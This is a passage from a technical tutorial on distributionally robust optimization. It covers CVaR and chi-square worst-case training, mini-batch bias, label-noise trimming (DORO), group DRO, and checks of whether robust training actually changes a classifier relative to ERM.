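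mean of (ℓᵢ − η)₊² = (1 + 2ρ) × (mean of (ℓᵢ − η)₊)².

The left side divided by the squared mean never decreases as η rises, so η is too high if this ratio exceeds 1 + 2ρ. The search for η can start with the largest loss as the upper bound and, as the lower bound, the mean loss minus the standard deviation of the loss divided by √(2ρ). The lower bound is the exact solution if every mass is positive.

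Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for each of five labels. The loss is the squared error (θ − y)², and θ starts at 0. We set α = 0.4 and ρ = 0.75, the chi-square radius that matches this α.

| Label | Loss | Gradient | ERM mass | CVaR mass | Chi-square mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
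| 3 | 9 | −6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.651 |

For chi-square, the search for the threshold η starts between 0.32 and 9. Only one loss exceeds the first trial value, 4.66, which gives a ratio of 5, twice the required 2.5. The search therefore moves down and settles at η = 0.481. The weighted gradients are −2.8 for ERM, −5 for CVaR and −5.14 for chi-square, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.28, 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. The CVaR step lowers the CVaR from 6.5 to 4.25.

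### Fixing a penalty instead of a radius

Many implementations fix the multiplier λ and subtract λ times the divergence from the adversary's objective. For the chi-square divergence, η then solves a simpler equation, mean((ℓᵢ − η)₊) = λ. In the example, λ = 2.615 gives the same masses as ρ = 0.75.

The penalized and constrained forms no longer match once the model changes. After the chi-square step the losses vary less, and the same λ gives masses at a divergence of only 0.39. A fixed penalty therefore protects against smaller shifts as training evens out the losses. Levy and colleagues suggest tuning λ directly, since the right radius is usually unknown. Anyone who needs a guarantee at a stated radius should compute the constrained worst-case risk of the trained model.

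### Descending on the dual

A full pass through the data before every step is slow. When η and any multiplier are treated as variables, the dual of the worst-case risk is an ordinary average over examples, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it over θ and η together, one example at a time. For CVaR, an example with a loss above η changes θ by −(γ/α)∇ℓ and raises η by a small step times (1/α − 1). Any other example leaves θ unchanged and lowers η by the small step. The increases and decreases in η balance when a fraction α of the losses is above η.

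With α = 0.01 and η at the right level, 99 of every 100 examples contribute nothing to the model's gradient, and the remaining example's gradient is multiplied by 100. If η starts too low, many examples get this multiplier. Levy and colleagues' bound on the number of gradients this method needs therefore grows like 1/α².

A radius constraint adds a third variable, λ, and the chi-square dual then contains the term (ℓ − η)₊²/(2λ), whose derivatives grow without bound as λ nears zero. In *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi (2016) report that gradient descent failed in extensive simulations, even with a lower limit on λ that shrank over time.

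Their alternative stores a mass for every example. Each step draws one example according to the masses, updates the model on it, then updates the masses. With a balanced search tree, the chi-square update takes order log n time. The method suits a radius of order 1/n. For the fixed radius that distribution shift requires, Levy and colleagues put the worst-case computation at order nρ/ε² for accuracy ε, which is no better than full-batch training when ρ is 1 or more.

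### Why a mini-batch understates the worst case

Applying the full-batch step to a random batch of b examples underestimates the worst-case risk on average, because η minimises the dual separately for each batch, while the true worst-case risk uses one η for the whole population. When b = 1, the only example gets all the mass and the method is ERM.

In the four-band hospital example with α = 0.1, the true CVaR is 1.0, the loss in band D. But 35% of ten-patient batches contain nobody from band D, and the CVaR of those batches is 0.5 or less.

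| Batch size | Average CVaR of a batch | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.183 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Whole population | 1.000 | 0 |

Ten times as many patients cut the bias about threefold, in line with a rate of 1/√b. Levy and colleagues prove the following limits, up to constants, for losses between 0 and M:

| Objective | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|
| CVaR | M/√(αb) |
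| Chi-square with radius ρ | M√((1 + ρ) log b / b) |
| Chi-square with penalty λ | M²/(λb) |
| Any of these, if the loss quantiles change at a rate of at most G | G/b |

Losses that take only two values attain the first three limits, up to logarithmic factors. The hospital example is unfavourable to CVaR because the loss jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 exactly at the cut-off. When losses are spread smoothly, the last row applies and the bias shrinks much faster.

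### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the average gradient of a very large batch at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the base batch has 10 examples and the target is a batch of 10,240, which is ten doublings. The learner draws a random level J, equal to 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and so on up to 10, then samples 10 × 2ᴶ examples. The estimate is

gradient on the first 10 examples + (1/probability of J) × (gradient on all the examples − average of the gradients on their two halves).

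Each half is a random batch, so the second bracket estimates how much the average gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability of J makes every doubling count once on average. When these changes are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the average gradient for a batch of 10,240. Each step uses only 110 examples on average.

This removes all the bias except that of the largest batch, but makes the gradient noisier. Levels near the top are rarely sampled, but their corrections are multiplied by factors in the hundreds. The corrections shrink fast enough to limit the variance for CVaR and penalised chi-square, but not for chi-square with a fixed radius. For the fixed radius, Levy and colleagues therefore optimise the penalised form over θ and λ, splitting the range of λ into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of two.

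### The 2020 results

For convex losses and chi-square sets, Levy and colleagues proved the first bounds on the number of gradient evaluations that do not depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. The gradient counts below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square, penalty λ | Chi-square, radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | n/ε² | n/ε² | n/ε² |
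| Stochastic descent on the dual | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | – |
| Multilevel | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε³ |
| Lower bound for any method | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε² |

The multilevel method is therefore optimal for the first two objectives. For a fixed chi-square radius, the paper left a gap of a factor of 1/ε between the upper and lower bounds.

In the experiments, plain mini-batches did better than full-batch training and the multilevel method. The experiments used linear classifiers trained on features from pretrained networks, with two datasets: ImageNet and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits and 600 typed ones. To get within 2% of the best objective, full-batch training needed 27 to 36 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. For penalised chi-square on ImageNet, training took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes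 with the full batch. The multilevel method, started from batches of 10, had not come within 2% on either dataset when the runs ended.

The bias was also much less harmful than the limits suggest. Nearly every batch size above 10 gave a negligible error, except for chi-square with a fixed radius on the digits. The batch objective understated the worst case by about as much as the theory predicts, but its minimiser was close to the true one. A practitioner can therefore start with ordinary batches of a few hundred examples and compute the worst-case risk on a much larger sample at the end.

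### Later improvements

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains predictors to minimize the CVaR of regret, the loss from acting on a prediction instead of the truth. Taking the threshold η from the quantile of each batch gave nearly the same results as solving for it exactly by bisection, and was generally faster.

KL has gained more. Its penalised objective is λ log of the mean of exp(ℓ/λ), and weights computed within a batch again give a biased gradient. Raw exponentials can also overflow. At λ = 0.01, exp(ℓ/λ) exceeds the range of single-precision numbers once the loss reaches 0.89. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, replace the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for large losses. Dropping a constant, they minimise over θ and η the mean of

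η + (λ/κ) log(1 + κ exp((ℓ − η)/λ)),

where κ is a small positive number. Since this is a plain average over examples, a batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient. The weight on an example is

exp(s)/(1 + κ exp(s)), with s = (ℓ − η)/λ,

which never exceeds 1/κ. The method thus trains against a modified KL divergence with a hard limit on the density ratio, like CVaR's.

The approximation changes the penalised risk little if κ times the average of L² under the KL adversary is small. In the hospital example with λ = 0.359, that average is 2.6, so κ = 0.001 changes the risk by less than 0.001. When a rare group has very high losses, the average can be far larger and the cap matters. A smaller κ also slows training. The bound on the error after N steps has one term of order 1/(κ√N) and another of order κ. Balancing them gives a rate of N^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many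 steps.

On California housing data with a linear model, the new gradient matched the batch method at a batch size of 1,000 and usually beat it at 10 and 100. The authors found that κ = 0.001 was the best compromise, because the approximation error was noticeable at 0.1 and training slowed down at 0.00001.

These guarantees assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. In *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give a method for non-convex losses and Cressie–Read sets with a fixed radius. The amount of computation per step does not depend on the size of the dataset.

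Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, combine a KL penalty with Adam, the optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter. Their method, ALSO, carries the masses over from one step to the next. Leaving out a momentum term, it multiplies each mass by

exp(step size × (loss − λ log(mass/starting mass)))

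and rescales the masses to sum to one. Early in training a high loss may only mean that the network has not learned much yet, and gradual updates avoid reacting to it at once. The authors prove convergence to an approximately stationary point after a total number of gradients of order 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the size of the remaining gradient. Such a point need not be near the best robust model.

ALSO had the best average score on 11 of 14 tabular datasets. Its gains over AdamW, a standard version of Adam, were mostly below 2%. Levy and colleagues' method beat AdamW on seven datasets, lost on six and tied on one. These scores are averages over whole test sets, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods do on the worst groups.

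### Corrupted labels

The main practical failure is that worst-case weights concentrate on bad data, and better optimisers do not fix this. When an example is mislabelled, a confident, correct prediction produces a very high loss. If 1% of examples are mislabelled and have the highest losses, they get 10% of the total weight under CVaR with α = 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, they can get up to 11% under chi-square and 22% under KL.

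Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, demonstrate the problem on the COMPAS recidivism data, using a small neural network and 5,049 training examples. CVaR and chi-square training had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. After that, robust training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM was barely affected, but both robust methods performed much worse.

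The label flips give clearer evidence than the removal step, which probably also deleted difficult but correct examples. The robust loss fell steadily while accuracy fluctuated, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the instability. For chi-square, an oversized radius may have contributed to it. Zhai and colleagues set the radius to ½(1/α − 1)², which is 2.7 at α = 0.3, but 1.2 is enough to protect every group of that size.

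### Discarding the highest losses first

DORO changes one step of mini-batch training. It discards the fraction ζ of the batch with the highest losses and computes the worst-case weights on the rest. In the five-label example with ζ = 0.2, it drops the loss of 9. CVaR with α = 0.4 then puts mass 0.625 on the loss of 4 and 0.375 on one of the losses of 1. The gradient is −3.25 instead of −5, and θ moves to 0.325 instead of 0.5.

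The published algorithm rounds down the number of examples it discards, so a batch needs at least 1/ζ examples before it discards any. With ζ = 0.01, it discards none from a batch of 64.

The guarantee assumes that a share ζ of the training distribution comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from the clean source. If the fourth moment of the loss on clean data is bounded, the model that minimises the DORO risk has a clean worst-case risk that exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times ζ^(3/4) for CVaR and ζ^(1/4) for chi-square. No method can improve on these exponents in general. Reducing ζ tenfold shrinks the bound by a factor of 5.6 for CVaR but only 1.8 for chi-square.

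A second theorem bounds the risk of the worst group of share at least α by the larger of three times the DORO risk and

(3σ/α) × √(ζ/(1 − ζ)),

where σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. For an error rate of 0.3, α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, this is 1.65, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

The experiments are more encouraging. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic.

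| Worst-group accuracy (%) | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO beat its plain counterpart in all six comparisons, although the chi-square gain on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Training was also steadier with DORO. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square.

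These figures depend on group labels, which a learner often lacks, because Zhai and colleagues chose α, ζ and the best epoch by worst-group accuracy. None of the strategies they tried for selecting models without group labels, such as choosing the lowest CVaR or DORO risk, worked satisfactorily. DORO also had an extra setting to tune.

The best settings were not obvious in advance either. On CelebA, with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ζ = 0.005 and fell when too much data was discarded. In a separate test with ζ = 0.01, the best α was about 0.25, although the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data.

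*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) continues the theoretical work on outliers, with error guarantees and algorithms that run in polynomial time.

### Hard minorities and bad labels

Trimming can remove the people robust training should protect. With ζ = 0.1, DORO discards all of band D in the hospital example. The CVaR at α = 0.2 then appears to be 0.50, but its true value is 0.75. Training makes this worse because examples that DORO discards at every step never contribute a gradient, so their losses may never fall.

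A rule that sets weights from losses alone cannot distinguish rare cases from labeling errors. Suppose 1% of patients at one hospital have a rare disease that the model always misses, and at another hospital a clerk has entered the wrong diagnosis for 1% of patients. If the two sets of losses are identical, the rule assigns identical weights, even though the patients with the rare disease should be upweighted and the incorrect records ignored. Distinguishing the two cases requires a further assumption, such as the share of outliers in the data.

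The inputs often help distinguish random label errors from a hard group. Random errors are scattered among similar patients with low losses, while a hard group tends to occupy its own region of the input space. The smoothed input-only objective relies on this difference, so it fails if the errors are systematic, as when one clinic miscodes every patient over 80. Having a second reviewer check the labels on a sample of the highest-weight examples is more reliable, and it takes little work because the training weights identify which labels to check.

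### Signs of trouble

| Sign during training | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robust loss falls steadily but held-out accuracy jumps between epochs | Outliers | Inspect the highest-weight examples, then try trimming |
| The same few examples hold most of the mass in every epoch | Wrong labels or a small hard group | Recheck the labels and see whether the inputs cluster |
| The worst-case risk on the full training set is well above the batch average | Mini-batch bias | Use larger batches |
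| In dual training for CVaR, the share of losses above η stays far from α | A poor step size for η | Adjust it, or take η from the batch quantile |
| λ falls towards zero and only the highest loss has any mass | A radius too large for the sample | Reduce the radius |
| Infinite or undefined values under KL | Overflow | Subtract the largest loss before exponentiating, or use the capped form |
| Almost every training loss is close to zero | A network that fits all the training data | Compare the model with ERM on held-out data, because the weights have little left to change |

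## Checking that robust training changes the classifier

Robust training can reach a low worst-case risk and still return the same classifier as ERM. This happens when the adversary's gain depends only on the overall error rate, when one model already has the lowest losses at every level, or when a network fits all its training examples.

### The joint worst case of the error rate

Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the joint worst-case risk ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. The result holds for every f-divergence as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. For chi-square, the proof takes a few lines. A classifier with error rate p has a loss with variance p(1 − p), so

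worst-case error = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)).

This formula is exact while the adversary's weight on correct predictions, 1 − √(2ρp/(1 − p)), is not negative, which means for p up to 1/(1 + 2ρ). At that point the worst-case error reaches 1 and stays there. Below it, the slope in p is

1 + ½√(2ρ) × [√((1 − p)/p) − √(p/(1 − p))].

The last square root is at most 1/√(2ρ) in this range, so the slope is above ½ and the worst-case error rises with p.

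Suppose the first hospital could replace its diagnostic model with one that errs equally often in every age band. At ρ = 0.5 the two compare as follows:

| | Existing model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in bands A to D | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.35 in each |
| Source error | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Joint worst case | 0.758 | 0.827 |
| Input-only worst case | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Error at the second hospital | 0.43 | 0.35 |

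The joint criterion ranks the existing model above the even model, although the even model is far safer if the age mix changes. Tuning a regularisation penalty by the joint worst-case error is therefore equivalent to tuning it by source error. When the radius is large, the joint worst-case error can't even separate classifiers by source error. At ρ = 4.5, it equals 1 for every classifier with a source error of 10% or more.

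### Surrogate losses

Learners usually train on a surrogate such as the logistic loss, because the error rate is hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues show that with such a loss, the optimal robust classifier still predicts the most likely label at each input under the source distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has mass.

To see why, suppose 70% of patients at some input are ill and the robust classifier predicts "healthy" there. That prediction is optimal only if the adversary has given healthy patients more than 7/3 times the weight of ill ones. But predicting "healthy" results in a higher loss on the ill patients, and the adversary never gives patients with a higher loss a smaller weight.

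The theorem assumes that the source distribution is known exactly, the model can represent any function, and f is differentiable. It also assumes that the loss treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it leads to predicting the most likely label. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses meet both conditions.

Hu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic for a method designed for distribution shift. But it is correct under covariate shift, because the most likely label for each input is the same in the source and target distributions. In practice, the difficulty arises with restricted models.

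For these, a further theorem shows that robust training is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss. At any stationary point of the robust problem, multiplying the slope of the original loss by the adversary's weight at that loss value gives a new loss, and the same parameters are a stationary point of ERM with this new loss. The theorem covers finite samples and any model with a single real-valued output, including neural networks.

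KL gives a neat example. Let m be the margin, the label (+1 or −1) times the model's score, so that the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). With a fixed KL penalty of λ = 1, the robust objective is

log E_P[exp(ℓ)] = log(1 + E_P[exp(−m)]).

KL-robust logistic regression is equivalent to minimising the average of exp(−m), which is ordinary training with the exponential loss. On a mislabelled example with margin m = −3, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.95 and that of the exponential loss has size 20, so the exponential loss is much more sensitive to outliers.

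If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper one is too, provided that the adversary gives positive weight to examples with a margin of zero. This condition always holds for KL. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training will tend towards the best classifier for the source. The theorem proves less for a restricted model. Logistic and exponential losses can give a linear classifier different boundaries, and the equivalence doesn't show which boundary does better on a shifted population.

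### Why regression escapes

In regression the learner usually trains and tests with the same loss, so a steeper loss can protect against shift. Suppose 20% of patients at some input have a complication (coded 1) and the rest do not (coded 0). Under squared error, ERM predicts 0.2. A joint chi-square adversary with ρ = 0.125 can raise the share with complications to 0.2 + √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4, and the robust model predicts 0.4. If the share does rise to 40%, the robust model has a mean squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for ERM.

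With a cut-off of 0.5, both models' predictions give the decision "no complication". Increasing the radius can raise the robust prediction to 0.5 but no higher, because at 0.5 the two labels have equal losses and the adversary cannot increase the expected loss by reweighting them.

If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 0.3, robust training changes the decision at this input. That change is a mistake under covariate shift, because the share of patients with complications at this input is still 20%.

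### Density ratios at the level of groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to an adversary that can reweight every example separately. They instead divide the data into groups and require the density ratio to be constant within each group, so the distribution of inputs and labels inside a group stays fixed. The hospital's age-band calculations have this form. Unlike the joint worst case, the group-level worst case penalises uneven performance across groups, and it can favour a classifier with a higher source error. The weights also take little computation because there is only one per group.

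The experiments used linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. On the "adult" census dataset, ERM had a source error of 15.3% and a group-level worst-case error of 30.4%. Joint robust training gave 15.4% and 30.4%, and group-level training gave 18.7% and 19.1%. Across 12 such comparisons, group-level training had the lowest group-level worst-case error in 11 and roughly tied with ERM in the other. Joint training raised the source error in all 12 and improved the group-level worst-case error in only two.

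These results compare the methods on the criterion that the group-level method optimises, so we would expect that method to have some advantage. The groups were also classes or subclasses, so these are label shifts. For covariate shift, the groups should depend only on the inputs.

### Models that are already correct

Robust training and ERM sometimes agree because no better model exists. Duchi and Namkoong give a sufficient condition: there is a parameter θ* such that, for every threshold t, a loss of at least t is no more likely under θ* than under any other parameter. The parameter θ* then has the lowest CVaR at every α. Every f-divergence risk is the largest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs, so θ* minimises all of these risks too.

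Linear regression satisfies the condition if y = θ*x + ε and the noise ε is symmetric around zero with a single peak at every x. With a wrong slope θ, the error is ε − (θ − θ*)x, which is the noise shifted away from zero. The error is then less likely to fall within any given interval centred on zero, so errors that are large in absolute value become more likely.

With standard normal inputs and noise, the error under slope θ is normal with variance 1 + (θ − θ*)². Every quantile of the squared error is therefore proportional to this variance, and so is every worst-case risk.

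| Mean squared error | Correct slope | Slope wrong by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 2.41 | 3.02 |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 3.15 | 3.93 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 3.25 | 4.06 |

The divergence changes the size of the bound but not the best slope. Duchi and Namkoong note that the robust estimate may be less efficient than least squares in this setting. If so, robust training adds sampling error without any benefit.

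When the noise is skewed, robust training with a joint set no longer agrees with ERM. In the complication example, ERM's prediction of 0.2 is the correct mean, yet the joint adversary moves the estimate to 0.4. An input-only adversary cannot do this in the regression, because the conditional risk at x is the noise variance plus (θ − θ*)²x², which is lowest at θ* for every x, whether or not the noise is symmetric. If covariate shift holds and the model has the right form, agreement with ERM is good news, because the ordinary model is already the best of its class for every target that the source covers.

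### Networks that fit every training point

A large network can reduce the loss on each training example almost to zero. If no loss exceeds 0.001, no reweighting of the training set can raise the average above 0.001, so the ERM solution is close to optimal for every uncertainty set, although its error on new data may still be large.

Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the effect of importance weights fades during training if the network can separate the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why this happens. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change from step to step, as they do in most robust training.

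The argument is simplest for a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is trained with squared error. However the examples are weighted, each gradient step adds a linear combination of their inputs to the parameters θ. Take two examples with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), labels 1 and 0, and start from θ = 0. Training can then reach only points of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = ⅔ and b = −⅓. Weighting the first example a hundred times more heavily changes the path of θ but not its final value. The general proof requires linearly independent inputs and a training error that converges to zero.

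For a classifier with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and only their direction converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that ordinary gradient descent on a linear model converges to the direction with the largest margin, which depends on the training points nearest the boundary. Zhai and colleagues find the same limit for reweighted training as long as the weight on each example converges to a positive value. The 2017 paper also showed that the direction converges much more slowly than the loss, so the example weights can still affect the classifier for a long period of training.

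For squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide fully connected networks behave like the linear model. Penalising the size of the parameters helps only if it stops the network from fitting the data. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε, plus an error that vanishes as width grows. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ERM, importance weighting and a group-robust method converged to the same linear model with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training loss no longer reached zero and the methods produced different models.

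The assumptions are strong. Networks this wide barely change their internal features during training, unlike most networks in use, and the theorems assume training without early stopping.

### Known groups and strong regularisation

Group robust optimisation, usually called group DRO, minimises the average loss of the worst group in a known list. It is the limit of the group-level sets above when the radius is large enough to put all the mass on any one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train it with one weight per group:

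1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

The tests used bird photographs (Waterbirds), celebrity faces (CelebA) and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). In each dataset, a feature such as the background predicts the label in most of the training data but not in the smallest groups. The figures below are test accuracies for the worst group.

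| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, every model fitted at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group. Group DRO then gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO gained 17 points despite perfect training accuracy, an exception that the paper's discussion does not address. Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the first two datasets, because a model that cannot fit every example fits the rare groups poorly unless their weights are raised.

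Small groups also overfit more. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group, which had 56 examples, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Adding C/√(group size) to each group's loss, with C tuned on validation data, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Reweighting groups defined partly by the label can, in general, change the distribution of labels given inputs as well as the distribution of inputs. But when each photograph determines its label, the distribution of labels given inputs stays fixed, so reweighting such groups is a covariate shift.

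Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use unlabelled inputs from the target to fix the input distribution at the target's, and let the adversary mix only the sources' distributions of labels given inputs. In a simulation with two sources, this gave a lower worst-case risk than group DRO or ERM, measured over the same set of mixtures that the method trains against. If all the sources share one relation between inputs and labels, every mixture is the same and the method reduces to importance weighting.

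### Smaller models, or less data

Limiting the network's size is another way to keep the training loss above zero. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, upweighted the minority groups of CelebA and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower.

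Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that memorise few examples. A model that relies on the background fits the majority and has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that relies on the bird itself may have to memorise many more examples if the bird is harder to recognise. In simulations, increasing the model's size no longer hurt the worst group when the groups were equal in size.

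Deleting majority examples until the groups are the same size works when reweighting fails, because it changes which points the network has to fit. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network. Deleting examples this way requires group labels and enough examples in the smallest group to learn from.

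A compromise is to keep a large pretrained network and retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this setting if the data are not separable, but the usual ones are too small. For two normally distributed classes and squared error, they derive the minority weight that equalises the two error rates:

r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

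where π is the minority's share, r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors, so a 20% minority requires more than 2.5 examples per feature.

### Why stopping early helps

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study a simplified network whose features are free parameters. The time this network takes to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the training labels. If majority classes are R times as common as minority classes, ERM learns to tell the majority classes apart about √R times sooner than the minority classes. Weighting the loss by one over the square root of class frequency makes these times equal but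 does not change the final model.

A small convolutional network trained on four digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10, behaved similarly. ERM separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, all four had improved evenly by step 70. Reweighting is therefore useful only until ERM catches up. This experiment tested class imbalance, mainly on training data, so it doesn't show how long the benefit would last under a shift in the inputs.

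Stopping early can also improve the fit. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that, for logistic regression with more parameters than examples, the excess logistic risk vanishes for a model stopped early but diverges for one trained to convergence.

Smoothing losses across similar inputs, as the input-only method of Duchi and colleagues does, prevents the adversary from picking out individual labels. Smoothing does not help if a network fits every training point, because the losses are all zero and so are their averages. One can compute the smoothed losses on held-out data instead, but the resulting weights will have little effect unless training stops early or a penalty keeps the training loss up.

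### Tests on decisions

The simplest test compares the robust model with an ERM model trained with the same architecture, starting point and stopping rule. It measures the share D of held-out source inputs, which need no labels, on which the two models predict different labels. Their error rates can differ only because of those inputs. For any target with an input-only density ratio of at most 1/α, the error rates differ by at most D/α. For a chi-square set, they differ by at most D + √(2ρD(1 − D)). If the models disagree on 0.5% of inputs, these bounds are 2.5 percentage points at α = 0.2 and 7.6 points at ρ = 0.5. The robust model should disagree with the ERM model on clearly more inputs than two ERM models trained with different random seeds do.

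The next check is whether robust training has only moved the threshold. This can be tested by adjusting ERM's threshold until ERM predicts as many positives as the robust model. If the two then make nearly the same decisions, robust training has changed the scores but hardly their order, and moving the threshold would have taken less computation.

Where the two models disagree, the robust one may be worse, so the remaining comparison needs labeled data. It uses both models' error rates within regions of the input space, such as age bands, and then the input-only worst case of those error rates. The joint worst case doesn't help here because it gives the same ranking as average error. Suppose a binary classifier and its robust version disagree on 40 of 1,000 held-out patients, and the robust model is right on 26 of them. Its error rate is 1.2 percentage points lower, with a standard error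 of about 0.6 points, which is only weak evidence of an improvement.

If the models hardly differ, a useful check is to multiply the weights in one high-loss region by ten and retrain. If the decisions still do not change, the weights have no effect on them in this set-up. Training losses near zero would help explain this, because they indicate that the network fits every point. The next step is then a stronger penalty or earlier stopping. Recording D after each epoch helps choose the stopping point, because the disagreement may grow at first and then shrink as the two models approach the same limit.

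If the training losses in the region are well above zero, fitting a more flexible model there can help identify the cause. A lower held-out error means the original model has the wrong form. If the error does not change, the likely cause is randomness in the labels or information missing from the inputs, and reweighting cannot remove either.

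## Measuring what robustness costs and gains

A robust model whose decisions differ from ERM's may still be the worse choice. Which model is better depends on whether they are evaluated on the source distribution, the worst case in the uncertainty set, or the actual target distribution in deployment.

### Source cost, worst-case gain and target gain

Let θ_E be the model with the lowest source risk in some class, and θ_R the model with the lowest worst-case risk in the same class. Three differences describe the trade-off:

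source cost = E_P[ℓ(θ_R)] − E_P[ℓ(θ_E)]

worst-case gain = R(θ_E; P) − R(θ_R; P)

target gain = E_Q[ℓ(θ_E)] − E_Q[ℓ(θ_R)]

Of all models in the class, θ_E has the lowest source risk and θ_R has the lowest worst-case risk, so the source cost and the worst-case gain are never negative. The target gain can be positive or negative.

For chi-square sets the source cost also never falls as the radius grows. While all the adversary's weights are positive, the worst-case risk is m + ts, where m is the average loss, s is its standard deviation and t = √(2ρ). For an input-only set, s is the standard deviation of the conditional risk. Suppose that t₁ < t₂ and that the best models for these radii have values (m₁, s₁) and (m₂, s₂). Each model is the best at its own radius, so

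m₁ + t₁s₁ ≤ m₂ + t₁s₂

m₂ + t₂s₂ ≤ m₁ + t₂s₁.

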